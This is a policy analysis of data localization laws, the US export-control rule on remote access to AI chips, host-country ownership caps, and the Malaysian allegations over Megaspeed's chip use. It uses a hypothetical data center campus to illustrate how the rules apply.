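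On January 1, 2027, NITDA's *National Guideline for Cloud Computing in Nigeria* (2026) becomes mandatory for public bodies, cloud companies and data center operators within its scope. Financial companies have until the same day to comply with a central bank order to process and store all domestic payment data in Nigeria. AllAfrica's *Ahead January Deadline, Nigeria Eyes $50m Savings From Data Localization* (2026) reports that many of them built their systems on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds and are having trouble moving.

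### When a foreign court orders the data

Suppose a bank keeps its records with the American tenant on the campus, and US prosecutors obtain a warrant for some of them. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, the tenant has to hand over any of those records in its "possession, custody, or control", even though the servers are abroad. If the host bans foreign access to the records, the tenant may have to break one country's law to obey the other's. Congress passed the act while the Supreme Court was considering whether Microsoft had to hand over emails stored in Ireland.

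Under the CLOUD Act, American officials need a warrant or other legal order to obtain data, and the provider can challenge it in court. The act creates a procedure for conflicts with foreign law, but only if the foreign government has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States and the customer is neither American nor living in the United States. Britain and Australia had such agreements in force by 2024. For other countries, an American judge may still weigh the conflict under older legal principles, which makes the result harder to predict.

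A building operator that supplies only space, power and cooling has no access to a bank's files on the tenant's servers, so it has little to hand over. A host country worried about US orders for data therefore gains almost nothing by having a local company operate the building while an American company still runs the servers.

Host governments often claim similar powers themselves. Indonesia's Article 21 requires private operators to give Indonesian authorities access to data even when the servers are abroad.

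### What local encryption keys solve

Encryption can help if the provider can't use the keys. Where the keys are stored matters less. If the American tenant keeps them in a locked room on the campus but its staff can use them, it still controls the readable data, and a US order can compel it to hand that data over. If the bank holds the only keys on its own equipment, the tenant can hand over only encrypted files. The CLOUD Act doesn't require providers to build systems they can decrypt.

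This works well for backups and archives but less well for AI, because a large model needs readable text. The bank has to decrypt its records while the model runs, and someone who controls the server could in principle copy them. "Confidential computing", which Nvidia's recent data center chips support, reduces this risk by processing the records in protected parts of the chips that the server's administrators can't read. The bank then has to trust the chip's design and the system that verifies it, which usually come from American companies.

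Even with perfect encryption, the tenant knows who its customer is, when the customer uses the service and how much the customer pays. Local keys also don't stop the tenant from cutting off the service, whether by choice or under orders from its home government.

### The trade-law limit

Some host countries have agreed to limits on when they can require localization. Under Article 14.13 of the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a member can't require a company covered by the agreement to use or locate computing facilities in its territory as a condition for doing business there. "Computing facilities" means servers and storage devices for commercial use, so even a rule that only requires companies to keep a copy of their data in the country could violate the article.

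An exception allows measures that serve a legitimate public policy objective. The measure must not discriminate arbitrarily, serve as a disguised trade barrier, or restrict the location of computing more than the objective requires. A government that wants its regulators to have quick access to bank records could have trouble defending a full localization rule if a company could give them the same access from abroad. It would have a better case if foreign providers had repeatedly failed to supply records in time.

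By the end of 2024, the CPTPP was in force for Australia, Britain, Brunei, Canada, Chile, Japan, Malaysia, Mexico, New Zealand, Peru, Singapore and Vietnam. India, Indonesia, Nigeria, Thailand and Saudi Arabia are not members. Indonesia and Thailand belong to another trade agreement, the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, which has a similar clause but lets each government decide for itself whether its public policy makes localization necessary. Bilateral deals can add limits. For example, Indonesia made commitments on data transfers in its February 2026 trade agreement with the United States.

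The CPTPP clause also has large gaps. The chapter excludes government procurement and information that a company holds for a government, and its definition of a covered company excludes financial institutions. A member could therefore copy Indonesia's rule for state agencies and much of Nigeria's rule on payment data fairly safely. It would be more likely to need the public policy exception for a rule like India's.

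On the fictional campus, the clause would protect the Singaporean operator if the host were a member. The American tenant couldn't rely on its US nationality because the United States isn't in the agreement, but it might qualify through a subsidiary that does real business in a member country. A company can't bring a claim under this chapter itself, so it has to persuade a member government to bring one.

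### Data embassies

A data embassy is almost the opposite of localization. The host country lets a foreign government store data on its territory under the foreign government's own law. Estonia and Luxembourg agreed to set up the first one in 2017, so that Estonia would have backup copies of important state records in case its systems at home failed. Luxembourg's officials can't enter the premises without Estonia's consent.

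Saudi Arabia proposed to extend this idea to commercial AI. In April 2025 its Communications, Space and Technology Commission published a draft Global AI Hub Law with three kinds of hub:

- A private hub would be a data center for a foreign government's own use, under that government's law.
- An extended hub would let a company serve customers under the foreign country's law, based on an agreement between the two governments.
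- A virtual hub would let a provider in Saudi Arabia keep a foreign customer's data under the law of a foreign state that the Saudi government had approved.

Public comments on the Saudi consultation draft closed in May 2025. The draft had no legal force, and the private and extended hubs would also need agreements with foreign governments. A company couldn't rely on the draft to keep Saudi authorities from accessing its customers' data.

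The proposal makes sense for a country with cheap energy and few domestic customers for AI. Saudi Arabia would give up some authority over foreign data to attract data centers that might otherwise go elsewhere. It would keep control over the land and electricity, and could still require its own citizens' data to stay in the country.

A data embassy might not satisfy another country's localization law. India's telecom rule, for example, requires data to stay "within India", and a data hall in Riyadh is outside India even if it operates under Indian law. India would have to recognize the hub as an exception.

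### Does localization bring investment?

People who expect localization to bring investment mostly rely on forecasts. Anupam Shrivastava, who heads the data center company Submer in India, predicts a "massive surge" in Indian demand from the telecom rules, but his company stands to benefit. Nigeria wants $250 million of private investment within 12 months of its new cloud policy and $750 million within 24, according to allAfrica's *FG Unveils National Digital Cloud Policy, Targets $750m Investment in 24 Months* (2026). It's too early to know whether the policy will meet these targets.

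The Nigerian government also says that localization will save the $50 million a year that financial institutions and digital infrastructure companies spend on hosting data abroad. But they will still have to pay to host the data in Nigeria. The country may save foreign currency, but it will spend some of that on imported servers. This spending would take 15 years to add up to $750 million, so investors will need many other customers, including the government.

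The evidence on costs is somewhat better. In 2019 Indonesia's government dropped a plan to make private companies store data in the country because it wanted a favorable business climate, according to *Firms based in Indonesia prefer to store data overseas* (The Jakarta Post, 2019). One person interviewed for the article said cloud services were much cheaper than building data centers in Indonesia. *The Costs of Data Localisation* (Bauer et al., 2014) used an economic model to estimate that proposed or enacted data rules would reduce GDP by 0.5% in Indonesia and 0.1% in India. The model covered broader data restrictions than localization alone, and the paper's publisher, the European Centre for International Political Economy, favors free trade. The results are also simulated and predate the AI boom.

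Local hosting isn't always more expensive. Oke points out that the fall of Nigeria's currency has sharply raised the price of cloud services priced in dollars. But most Nigerian data centers have to generate their own electricity because the grid is unreliable.

If investment rises after a localization rule, the rule may not be the cause. India's February 2026 budget included a tax holiday until 2047 for eligible foreign cloud companies that use Indian data centers, according to the government's Press Information Bureau (2026). The bureau also cites a United Nations estimate that data centers made up more than a fifth of the value of new foreign investment projects worldwide in 2025. Much of India's new capacity would probably have come without the telecom rules.

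Nigeria's January deadline could provide better evidence of localization's effects. Payment companies have to move their data into the country, while many other businesses can leave theirs abroad, and both groups face the same weak currency and unreliable grid. If local hosting grows much faster among payment companies, localization is probably the reason. Researchers could then compare what each group pays for hosting.

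## Meeting US export-control conditions on AI chips

Even after a host country approves a data center's site, owner and handling of data, the project may still need the US government's permission before its chips can arrive. The current terms are in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that took effect on November 19, 2026. Companies must comply with it now, while BIS collects comments until January 19, 2027, and decides whether to revise it.

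### From buying chips to renting them

Until November, a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it wasn't allowed to buy. BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data center in Malaysia could therefore import Nvidia's chips and rent them to a developer in Shenzhen. To buy the chips itself, the developer would have needed a license, and from November 2023 so would its subsidiaries anywhere in the world.

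In January 2025, its last month, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a license for advanced chips worldwide, exempting close allies but giving most other countries an allocation of 790 million TPP to last through 2027. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that BIS would normally approve licenses up to that amount and refuse them beyond it. Some companies could qualify for separate authorizations. The rule also controlled exports of the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models.

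Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) likens the scheme to wartime rationing. SIA (2025), the American chip industry's trade association, complained that BIS had written the rule without formal consultation or accurate market data. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of it. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, according to Baker Botts' *Post-Recission Forecasting the Trajectory of the New U.S. AI Chip Policy*. BIS never enforced the allocations.

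The announcement left an apparently unintended gap. The Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 license requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies to a different section of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing the new rule, exporters couldn't tell whether it had also suspended the old requirement, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Some evidently thought it had. Arise TV's *US Moves to Block Chinese Firms from Accessing Advanced Nvidia Chips* reports that a chip industry source told Reuters companies may have exported hundreds of thousands of advanced chips this way. That is one anonymous estimate, so the real number could be very different.

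On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance that any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau needs a license for advanced chips, even if the company itself is in Malaysia or Thailand, and that this requirement had been in force all along. But BIS also let "bona fide" data center operators keep using the chips they already had "until further notice". Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement for Exports* (2026) interprets this permission as covering chips that may have arrived without a valid license. Holland & Knight (2026) point out that BIS didn't define "bona fide". A host country may therefore have data centers running on chips that BIS could order out of use at any time.

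The May guidance covered chips that Chinese-owned companies hold themselves. The November rule extends the controls to chips they rent. It also formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule, including the country allocations and the control on model weights.

### Four checks on a shipment

Suppose the fictional 100-megawatt campus is in Thailand and a supplier wants to ship it B300s. The supplier has to check four things.

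1. **The chip.** The rule covers advanced processors like the B300 and the servers that contain them. It doesn't cover high-bandwidth memory sold separately.
2. **The recipient's headquarters.** If the recipient or its ultimate parent is based in a D:5 country or Macau, the supplier needs a license wherever the chips are going.
3. **The destination.** The supplier now needs a license for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS says have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. It doesn't need this license if the recipient is headquartered in the United States or has an American ultimate parent, provided that someone files the required reports.
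4. **The remote users.** If the supplier knows that the data center will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in D:5 or Macau, it needs a license regardless of the country.

On the campus, the American tenant passes the second check and is exempt from the third. The Chinese-owned tenant needs a license because of its parent. The Singaporean operator would also need a license to buy chips for its own cloud service, even if it never had a Chinese customer.

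The reports are monthly, according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) states that the party exporting, re-exporting or transferring the chips must file the reports. For a new shipment, that party is probably the supplier, so an American tenant may have to give its supplier the information the reports require.

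The exemption covers only the license requirement for the five countries. An American cloud company that rents 300 B300s to a Chinese developer exceeds the limit in the fourth check and still needs a license. The rule also restores older license requirements for two other country groups, D:1 and D:4, which include Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. BIS describes the exemption as applying to the five countries, so an American company building in Riyadh apparently can't use it.

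BIS says it will review license applications to serve Chinese remote users case by case, so it may approve some. It may attach conditions similar to those in a January 2026 rule on sales to China itself (Federal Register, 2026). That rule applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000, which includes the H200 but not the B300. The buyer must screen its remote users, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment. The applicant must also list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other places.

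### How the rule reaches chips that have already arrived

The November rule still doesn't define renting out computing power as an export. Instead, BIS controls the chips according to what the data center will do with them. This is straightforward for a new shipment, because the supplier can ask about the data center's customers before shipping.

BIS can require a license for chips already in the country because US export law counts a change in a product's use or user within a foreign country as an "in-country transfer," even if nobody moves the product. Suppose the American tenant imported 10,000 B300s to serve Thai companies and later rents 250 of them to a Chinese developer. Those 250 have a combined TPP of 15 million, so the change of use requires a license. BIS says that whoever makes the transfer, such as the data center's owner or operator, must get the license, even if they had no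 part in the original purchase.

The November rule also applies to chips built into foreign equipment. US export law ordinarily doesn't cover a foreign-made product with only a small proportion of American parts. The rule removes that exemption, so a server from a Malaysian factory is covered if it contains the controlled chips and the supplier knows they are going to a data center above the limit.

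Controlling chips rather than cloud services lets BIS rely on powers it already has, which may have helped it avoid doubts about its authority over cloud access. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) discusses a bill meant to fill that perceived gap in authority. Wiley concludes that the rule greatly narrows BIS's older position on cloud computing without overturning it. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier data centers with Chinese customers "contestable", so a company that BIS accuses over past rentals would have an argument in its defense.

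### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, the same as the H200, and a B300 has about 60,000. The limit therefore works out to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 B300s

| Amount | H100s | B300s | Share of the campus's 35,700 B300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million TPP (2026 limit for Chinese remote users) | 760 | 200 | 0.6% |
| 790 million TPP (2025 allocation for a whole country) | 50,000 | 13,200 | 37% |

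The Diffusion Rule's allocation limited a country's chip imports over about three years, whoever used the chips, so it could have stopped the campus from filling its halls even if every customer was Thai. The November rule sets no national quota for Thailand. The American tenant could install 30,000 B300s without a license, as long as it stayed within the limit for Chinese customers and the reports met the rule's requirements. For a host that wants a large data center industry and doesn't depend on Chinese demand, the new rule is much less restrictive.

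The limit for Chinese customers is low. With cooling and other equipment, 200 B300s need a little over half a megawatt, barely enough for the building to count as a data center under Thailand's new policy. Singapore requires a data center license only for facilities with more than ten times as much computing load. A data center can therefore be too small to need a license from its host country but large enough to need one from the US.

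Still, most ordinary business use is well under the limit. The large bank in the localization example needed at most 50 B300s, even with ample spare capacity for busy hours and backups. A Chinese bank's branch in Bangkok could run the same workload with a quarter of the permitted amount. But a chatbot for 100 million people needed about 4,600 chips, so a Chinese company offering one from Thailand would need its provider to get a license.

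The limit doesn't rule out training models, either. TPP measures how fast the chips are, and a customer can use them for as long as it likes. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 200 B300s for a year and gets 40% of their rated 8-bit speed:

200 × 5,000 trillion × 40% × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. A developer within the limit could do more than half of that work in a year. This would be far too slow to compete with the leading labs in 2026, but it is enough for serious research on smaller models. The developer could do more with older chips. The B300's TPP is based on its speed on 4-bit numbers, so 760 H100s have the same TPP as 200 B300s but can do about one and a half times as many 8-bit operations per second.

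As chips improve, the limit will cover fewer of them but about the same amount of computing power. Thailand's megawatt tiers will each cover more computing power, since each generation of chips does more computing with the same electricity.

### Splitting up a large order

Computing power counts together toward the limit if it comes from "linked data centers", which are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. A cloud company therefore can't spread a single cluster across three buildings and count each one separately. But if a Chinese developer rented 150 B300s from each of ten unrelated companies that didn't connect their sites, each company would probably be within the limit. The ten small clusters would be much less useful than a single cluster of 1,500 for training one large model, but they would work well for running finished models.

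It is less clear whether to combine the computing power of several Chinese customers in one building. BIS describes computing power provided to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster's summary refers to "companies". Three Chinese customers with 100 B300s each would have 6 million TPP individually and 18 million together, and a careful operator would use the combined figure.

The definition of a single data center also matters. The fictional campus has two tenants with separate servers. If the Chinese-owned tenant runs 1,000 B300s for itself and BIS treats the whole campus as one data center, a shipment to the American tenant would go to a data center that exceeds the limit. That would be strange, since the American company doesn't control its neighbor, and BIS may well treat the two sets of servers separately. But an American tenant with a Chinese-owned neighbor would be wise to ask BIS before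 signing a lease. Operators might find it simpler to put Chinese customers in a separate building, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider something similar.

### What companies have to find out about customers

BIS requires data centers and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns part of a customer or controls it, directly or through other companies. If a Chinese investor owns 10% of a Thai cloud company, for example, the supplier must find out about that investor and satisfy itself about who controls the company, although the stake doesn't automatically make the company Chinese-headquartered.

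The license requirement depends on what a company knows, and US export law defines knowledge broadly. Knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoids finding out. A data center that rents 2,000 chips to a newly formed company in Singapore and never asks about its owners can't safely claim ignorance.

The rule also covers computing power that reaches a Chinese company through someone else, such as a reseller. The American tenant might rent 500 B300s to a Thai software company that then rents them to a developer in Hangzhou. The tenant sees only the Thai company's name and payments. To protect itself, the tenant would have to require the Thai company to identify its customers, and would need the right to cut off any customer it can't identify. The building's operator is another step removed and would need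 a similar clause in its lease with the tenant.

Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products an online store shows or the videos in a social media feed, are exempt, and BIS doesn't consider them the same kind of security threat. The exemption could be worth a lot to Southeast Asian data centers, because Chinese e-commerce and social media companies are obvious customers for this work.

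The exemption is also the part of the rule that companies will find easiest to abuse. A customer can switch the same chips from ranking videos to training a language model, and the name and bill might look identical. A data center that relies on the exemption therefore has to know how the chips are used as well as who is renting them, which no other part of the rule requires in the same way. Without checks on the programs, or at least on patterns of use, it would have to rely on what the customer says.

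### Deadlines and penalties

Data centers that were already providing more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions", which could stop them from getting new chips. Morrison Foerster notes that the interaction between this deadline and the recommender exemption needs careful reading. Suppliers also have a conditional 30-day allowance for shipments already on their way when the rule took effect.

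The usual penalties for breaking US export law also apply, including up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for a willful violation. For a foreign data center, the greater danger may be being put on the Entity List, which names foreign companies and people to whom suppliers can't send controlled American technology without a license. A cloud company on the list would have trouble replacing its chips and might lose customers quickly.

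Host governments face consequences of their own. The Commerce Department says that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion", and it lists what it may do to them:

- restrict imports from the country into the United States
- require licenses for more exports of advanced chips
- lower the country's status in the US export-control system

It can also put the people and companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. Import restrictions are the most unusual of these measures, because they could hurt Thai factories that have nothing to do with AI. BIS's explanation of the rule doesn't set a clear test for when a government is tolerating evasion. A government that knows about a smuggling ring and does nothing would presumably qualify, but it is less clear whether one that never required data centers to identify their customers would. Malaysia is considering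 a law on monitoring data centers and their chips.

The Commerce Secretary can also add countries to the five after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Wang (2026) says in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting* that the rule gives the Secretary wide discretion over which buyers will face more safeguards. A host outside the five therefore has some reason to prepare for the same requirements.

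### Three ways to own a data center in Thailand

Thailand, one of the five countries, is a good test of how the US exemption works alongside a host's ownership rules. Its telecom regulator, the NBTC, has proposed moving data centers to the type 3 license, under which foreigners must own less than half of the shares and must not have dominant influence. The proposal is not yet in force, but if it were, an American cloud company that wanted to use B300s in Thailand would have three main options.

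| Structure | Under the proposed Thai rules | Under the US rule for the five countries |
|---|---|---|
| American company owns the building and the chips | Fails the ownership cap | Exempt, with monthly reports |
| American company rents space in a Thai-owned building and owns the chips | Passes if the cap covers only the building's operator | Exempt, with monthly reports |
| Joint venture with a 51% Thai owner owns the chips | Passes if the American partner doesn't have dominant influence | Probably needs a license |

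The US column is partly inferred from the rules' wording, since BIS's explanation doesn't discuss host countries' ownership caps. The separate limit on Chinese remote users still applies in all three cases.

**The American company owns everything.** It would normally hold the building and the chips through a Thai subsidiary. The subsidiary is exempt despite being Thai, because its ultimate parent is American. But it would be 100% foreign-owned, which the type 3 license would prohibit. The American company would have to sell more than half of the subsidiary or change the structure.

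**The American company is a tenant.** Thai investors own most of the operator, and the American company rents space in the halls for its own servers. According to Morrison Foerster, the US exemption depends on where the "ultimate consignee" or end user is headquartered. In US export law, the ultimate consignee is the main party abroad that receives the goods, not a shipping agent or other go-between. The operator supplies space, power and cooling but never owns or uses the chips, so the tenant should qualify. The shipping documents should name the tenant even if the operator's staff unload the servers and plug them in.

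This works only if Thailand doesn't count the American tenant as a data center operator. If it does, the tenant's subsidiary has to meet the ownership cap too.

The tenant might lease its chips instead of buying them. If a Thai leasing company buys 5,000 B300s and leases them all to the American tenant, the leasing company may be the ultimate consignee, but the tenant could still be the end user. Morrison Foerster describes the exemption as covering either one, so the lease might qualify, although the parties would want confirmation from BIS before ordering.

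Suppose a joint venture owns the chips, with 51% of the venture held by a Thai energy company and 49% by an American company. The venture has its headquarters in Bangkok, so it can be exempt from the license requirement only if its ultimate parent is American. The Thai company would normally be the parent because it holds 51% of the shares. The supplier would then need a license for chips that it could have sent to the American partner without one.

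The partners could argue that the American company is the real parent because it controls the venture in practice, perhaps because it appoints the chief executive and must approve the budget. But the Thai ban on foreign dominance covers that kind of influence, so much of the evidence they would show BIS to keep the exemption could also lose them the Thai license. If the American company gave up that influence, that would help with the NBTC but leave the partners almost no basis for calling the venture American.

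Layered ownership doesn't solve this. An American company could use a Thai holding company to get about 74% of the profits, as in the earlier example, and might still pass the Thai share test. But Thai investors would hold the majority at each level, so the company at the top of the chain would probably be Thai, even though most of the money was American.

An ownership cap can therefore disqualify a project from the US exemption if it applies to the company that owns the chips, but should not if it applies only to the company that runs the building. This gives the NBTC a strong practical reason to state clearly which companies its type 3 license would cover.

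### What a host could do differently

A host that wants local investors to share in the profits could let a joint venture own the building while the American company owns the chips. The local investors would miss out on the cloud business, which may well be the more profitable part. But they would avoid owning hardware that loses value quickly and that they might need American permission to sell.

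The joint venture could also buy the chips and lease all of them to its American partner, which might make that partner the end user. Otherwise, it could apply for a license. BIS may have little reason to refuse a well-known Thai company with an American partner and no Chinese customers. The main problems would then be delay and uncertainty, which can be serious for a venture that has borrowed money expecting its chips to arrive in a particular month.

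Other ownership rules fit the American exemption more easily. A local subsidiary of an American company can apparently meet Indonesia's conditions for running public systems. Singapore mainly requires companies to disclose changes in ownership, which doesn't affect where the parent is based. The only host-country measures that conflict directly with the exemption are those that require local majority ownership or local control of the company that owns the chips.

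If an ownership cap applies to companies that already have chips, they may need time to get US licenses. Suppose an American company imports 20,000 B300s through its own Thai subsidiary, and a new law then forces it to sell 51% of the subsidiary. The same Thai company would still hold the chips, so it isn't clear that the sale would count as a transfer under US law. The subsidiary's next shipment would probably need a license, though, because it would no longer have an American parent. If the American company instead sold the servers to a new Thai company, the sale itself would probably require a license because the user would change. Thailand could reduce the risk by exempting existing operators or giving them enough time to apply.

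These conditions matter little in a country where advanced chips don't need a destination-based license. Australia, for example, could require a data center to have local owners without jeopardizing a US exemption, because the data center wouldn't need one. But the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the license requirement, so this could change during the life of a building.

### Is the rule justified?

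The basic case for the rule is that it made little sense to restrict chip shipments but not remote access. A Chinese developer that BIS considers dangerous with 10,000 advanced chips in Shenzhen would be almost as dangerous using the same chips over the internet. BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of the old ones. It worries that Chinese companies could use the computing power for military and intelligence purposes, including cyberattacks and weapons development. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips make up almost half of China's AI compute, which suggests that a ban on shipments alone misses a lot.

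BIS also made the rule narrower than the Diffusion Rule. It doesn't restrict most business use by Chinese companies, exempts recommender systems and doesn't cap a country's total chip imports. 박 (2026) points out in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* that the rule doesn't ban chip exports to the five countries.

The objections about cost seem valid but limited. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, told Bloomberg that the rule would reduce demand for AI computing in Southeast Asia's existing and new data centers. If Chinese companies were going to rent a large part of that capacity, some of it will now stand empty or never get built. That is partly the rule's purpose, so the fairer complaint is that host countries bear much of the cost of an American security policy they had no vote on.

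The exemption for American companies is harder to defend because it depends on where a company has its headquarters, not on its record. A Thai telecom company that has never misused a chip needs a license that a Delaware startup with no record may not need. The United States can investigate a company like Microsoft more easily than a new cloud company in Johor, and a large American firm is probably less likely to lose track of servers. But the exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones in countries that are trying to build their own. BIS could reduce the unfairness by offering the same exemption to foreign companies that file the monthly reports and agree to inspections.

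Enforcement will also be difficult because the rule depends on companies learning who is behind their customers, and a developer that wants to hide can use resellers and newly registered companies. Large, lasting clusters are harder to disguise than small ones, so the rule will probably do more to stop the biggest training runs than to stop everyday use. Some Chinese demand may move to chips that the United States doesn't control, which would help Huawei if it could make enough of them. For now, the much lower output of Chinese chipmakers limits this shift.

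Host governments and investors may find frequent changes to the rules harder to deal with than the current rule itself. In less than two years, the United States adopted a system of national quotas, abandoned it, issued guidance on the remaining rules and then introduced a new system. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the latest rule, and Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports divisions within the administration over how to regulate chip sales abroad. President Trump was due in China the same week, so investors also had to consider that the rule might become part of a trade negotiation.

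A data center lasts much longer than any of these policies has so far. If a host country designs its licenses around the exact terms of the November rule, they could be outdated by the time a campus opens. It would be safer to set separate ownership conditions for the building and the chips, and to let companies reapply if American rules change.

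## Checking which chips are installed and who uses them

A license condition about chips or customers only works if officials can find out when a company breaks it. Malaysia had this problem in November 2026, when the United States blacklisted a cloud company with a Malaysian subsidiary over the risk that it would divert Nvidia chips to China. Malaysian officials had to ask customs whether any of the company's chips had left the country, and no Malaysian rule required data center operators to report who had been using the chips.

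### What officials need to find out

On the fictional 100-megawatt campus, the host needs five facts, and different companies hold them.

| Fact | Who knows it | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and number of chips | The tenant that installed them | Total computing power, and whether US export rules apply |
| Legal owner of the chips | The tenant, or a company that leases to it | Ownership caps, and who may sell or move the chips |
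| Tenant | The building's operator | Which company has to answer for a data hall |
| Remote user | The tenant, or a reseller | Limits on who may rent computing power |
| Remote user's ultimate parent | The user, and company registers in several countries | Whether the United States treats the user as Chinese |

The operator is the easiest company to license, but it reliably knows only its tenant's name, not which chips are installed or who uses them. Information about users also goes out of date faster than information about chips, because a server may stay in its rack for years, while a remote user can start and stop renting within an hour. If a company reports only once, before the building opens, its report will soon be wrong about the users.

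### Malaysia's permit for chips that leave

Since July 2025, companies have needed a permit to export advanced American AI chips from Malaysia or ship them through it, but not to import them. The Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) issues the permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). Giving customs false information about such goods is a serious offense under a separate law.

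To tell whether chips have gone missing, officials need a simple stock count:

chips that should be in the country = chips imported − chips exported with a permit − chips scrapped

The permit system gives MITI data only on exports. MITI has to get import data from customs, and a customs entry for a container of servers may not list which chips are inside or how many.

The permit also covers only the physical movement of chips, so it doesn't apply when a developer in Shanghai rents chips in Johor. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports an industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market. The estimate could be far off, and the government has no register of users to check it against.

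MITI says Malaysia doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although it expects companies to take them into account. A Chinese customer therefore doesn't break Malaysian law merely by renting American chips in Johor. The minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that if one company under suspicion bought the chips for its own data center use, "I cannot see what law that we need to use" to investigate it.

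### The allegations in Johor

That company was Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023. MITI confirms that Speedmatrix is a tenant in Malaysian data centers and brought in its own servers and AI chips. The group faces two separate allegations, that Chinese companies used its chips remotely and that some chips physically went to China.

The New York Times made the remote-use allegation, reporting that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology company Alibaba at a Johor data center belonging to YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate (Tan, *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms*, 2026). YTL Power, which holds the conglomerate's data center business, denied helping China obtain Nvidia chips. It said that it complies with Malaysian law and US trade controls, and that the new US restrictions don't affect its data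 centers (SoyaCincau, *YTL Power denies helping China obtain Nvidia GPUs*, 2026). Megaspeed said it took its duties under US export law extremely seriously and welcomed "appropriate government scrutiny".

Reuters has since reviewed 110 entries from 2024 and 2025 in Megaspeed's internal records, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). The entries include an agreement with YTL DC South for 96 megawatts over seven years, worth $897 million. Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns, appears repeatedly as a customer. Two entries record refundable deposits of $2.12 billion and $1.52 billion for Apex's computing systems.

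One of the Apex agreements covers 2,248 "computing modules", and Speedmatrix separately ordered 2,248 servers with Nvidia's H200 chips. The matching numbers suggest, but don't prove, that Speedmatrix bought the servers for Apex. Reuters couldn't establish which deals went ahead, who ended up using the equipment or whether the companies got any US licenses they needed. The Straits Times' summary of the records includes no reply from Alibaba.

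The records make a business relationship between Megaspeed and Alibaba's subsidiary very likely, and they support the claim that Speedmatrix planned to use a YTL building. They don't show that Alibaba used chips in that building. Even if it did, the arrangement may have been legal at the time, because BIS didn't restrict such rentals until November 2026.

Shipping the chips to China without a license would be much more serious, but there is less public evidence for it. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said on November 13 that there had been no indication of Megaspeed moving Nvidia chips out of Malaysia. MITI and customs were still checking that day. Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that two Chinese companies installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed's founder, but this doesn't establish that the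 chips came through Malaysia.

MITI had visited data centers where Speedmatrix was a tenant. On November 10, Johari said the company wasn't under investigation because there was no "credible evidence" or formal request from a foreign government. Three days later, MITI said the visits were routine monitoring and didn't clear anyone. Officials can confirm on a visit that a hall contains servers, but without a list of what the tenant imported, they have little to compare them with.

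### The advisory on blacklisted companies

In November the United States added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to its Entity List, including Megaspeed, Apex, Speedmatrix and the Malaysian company MSFusion. Malaysia's investment agency is telling data center operators about the listing and advising them not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026).

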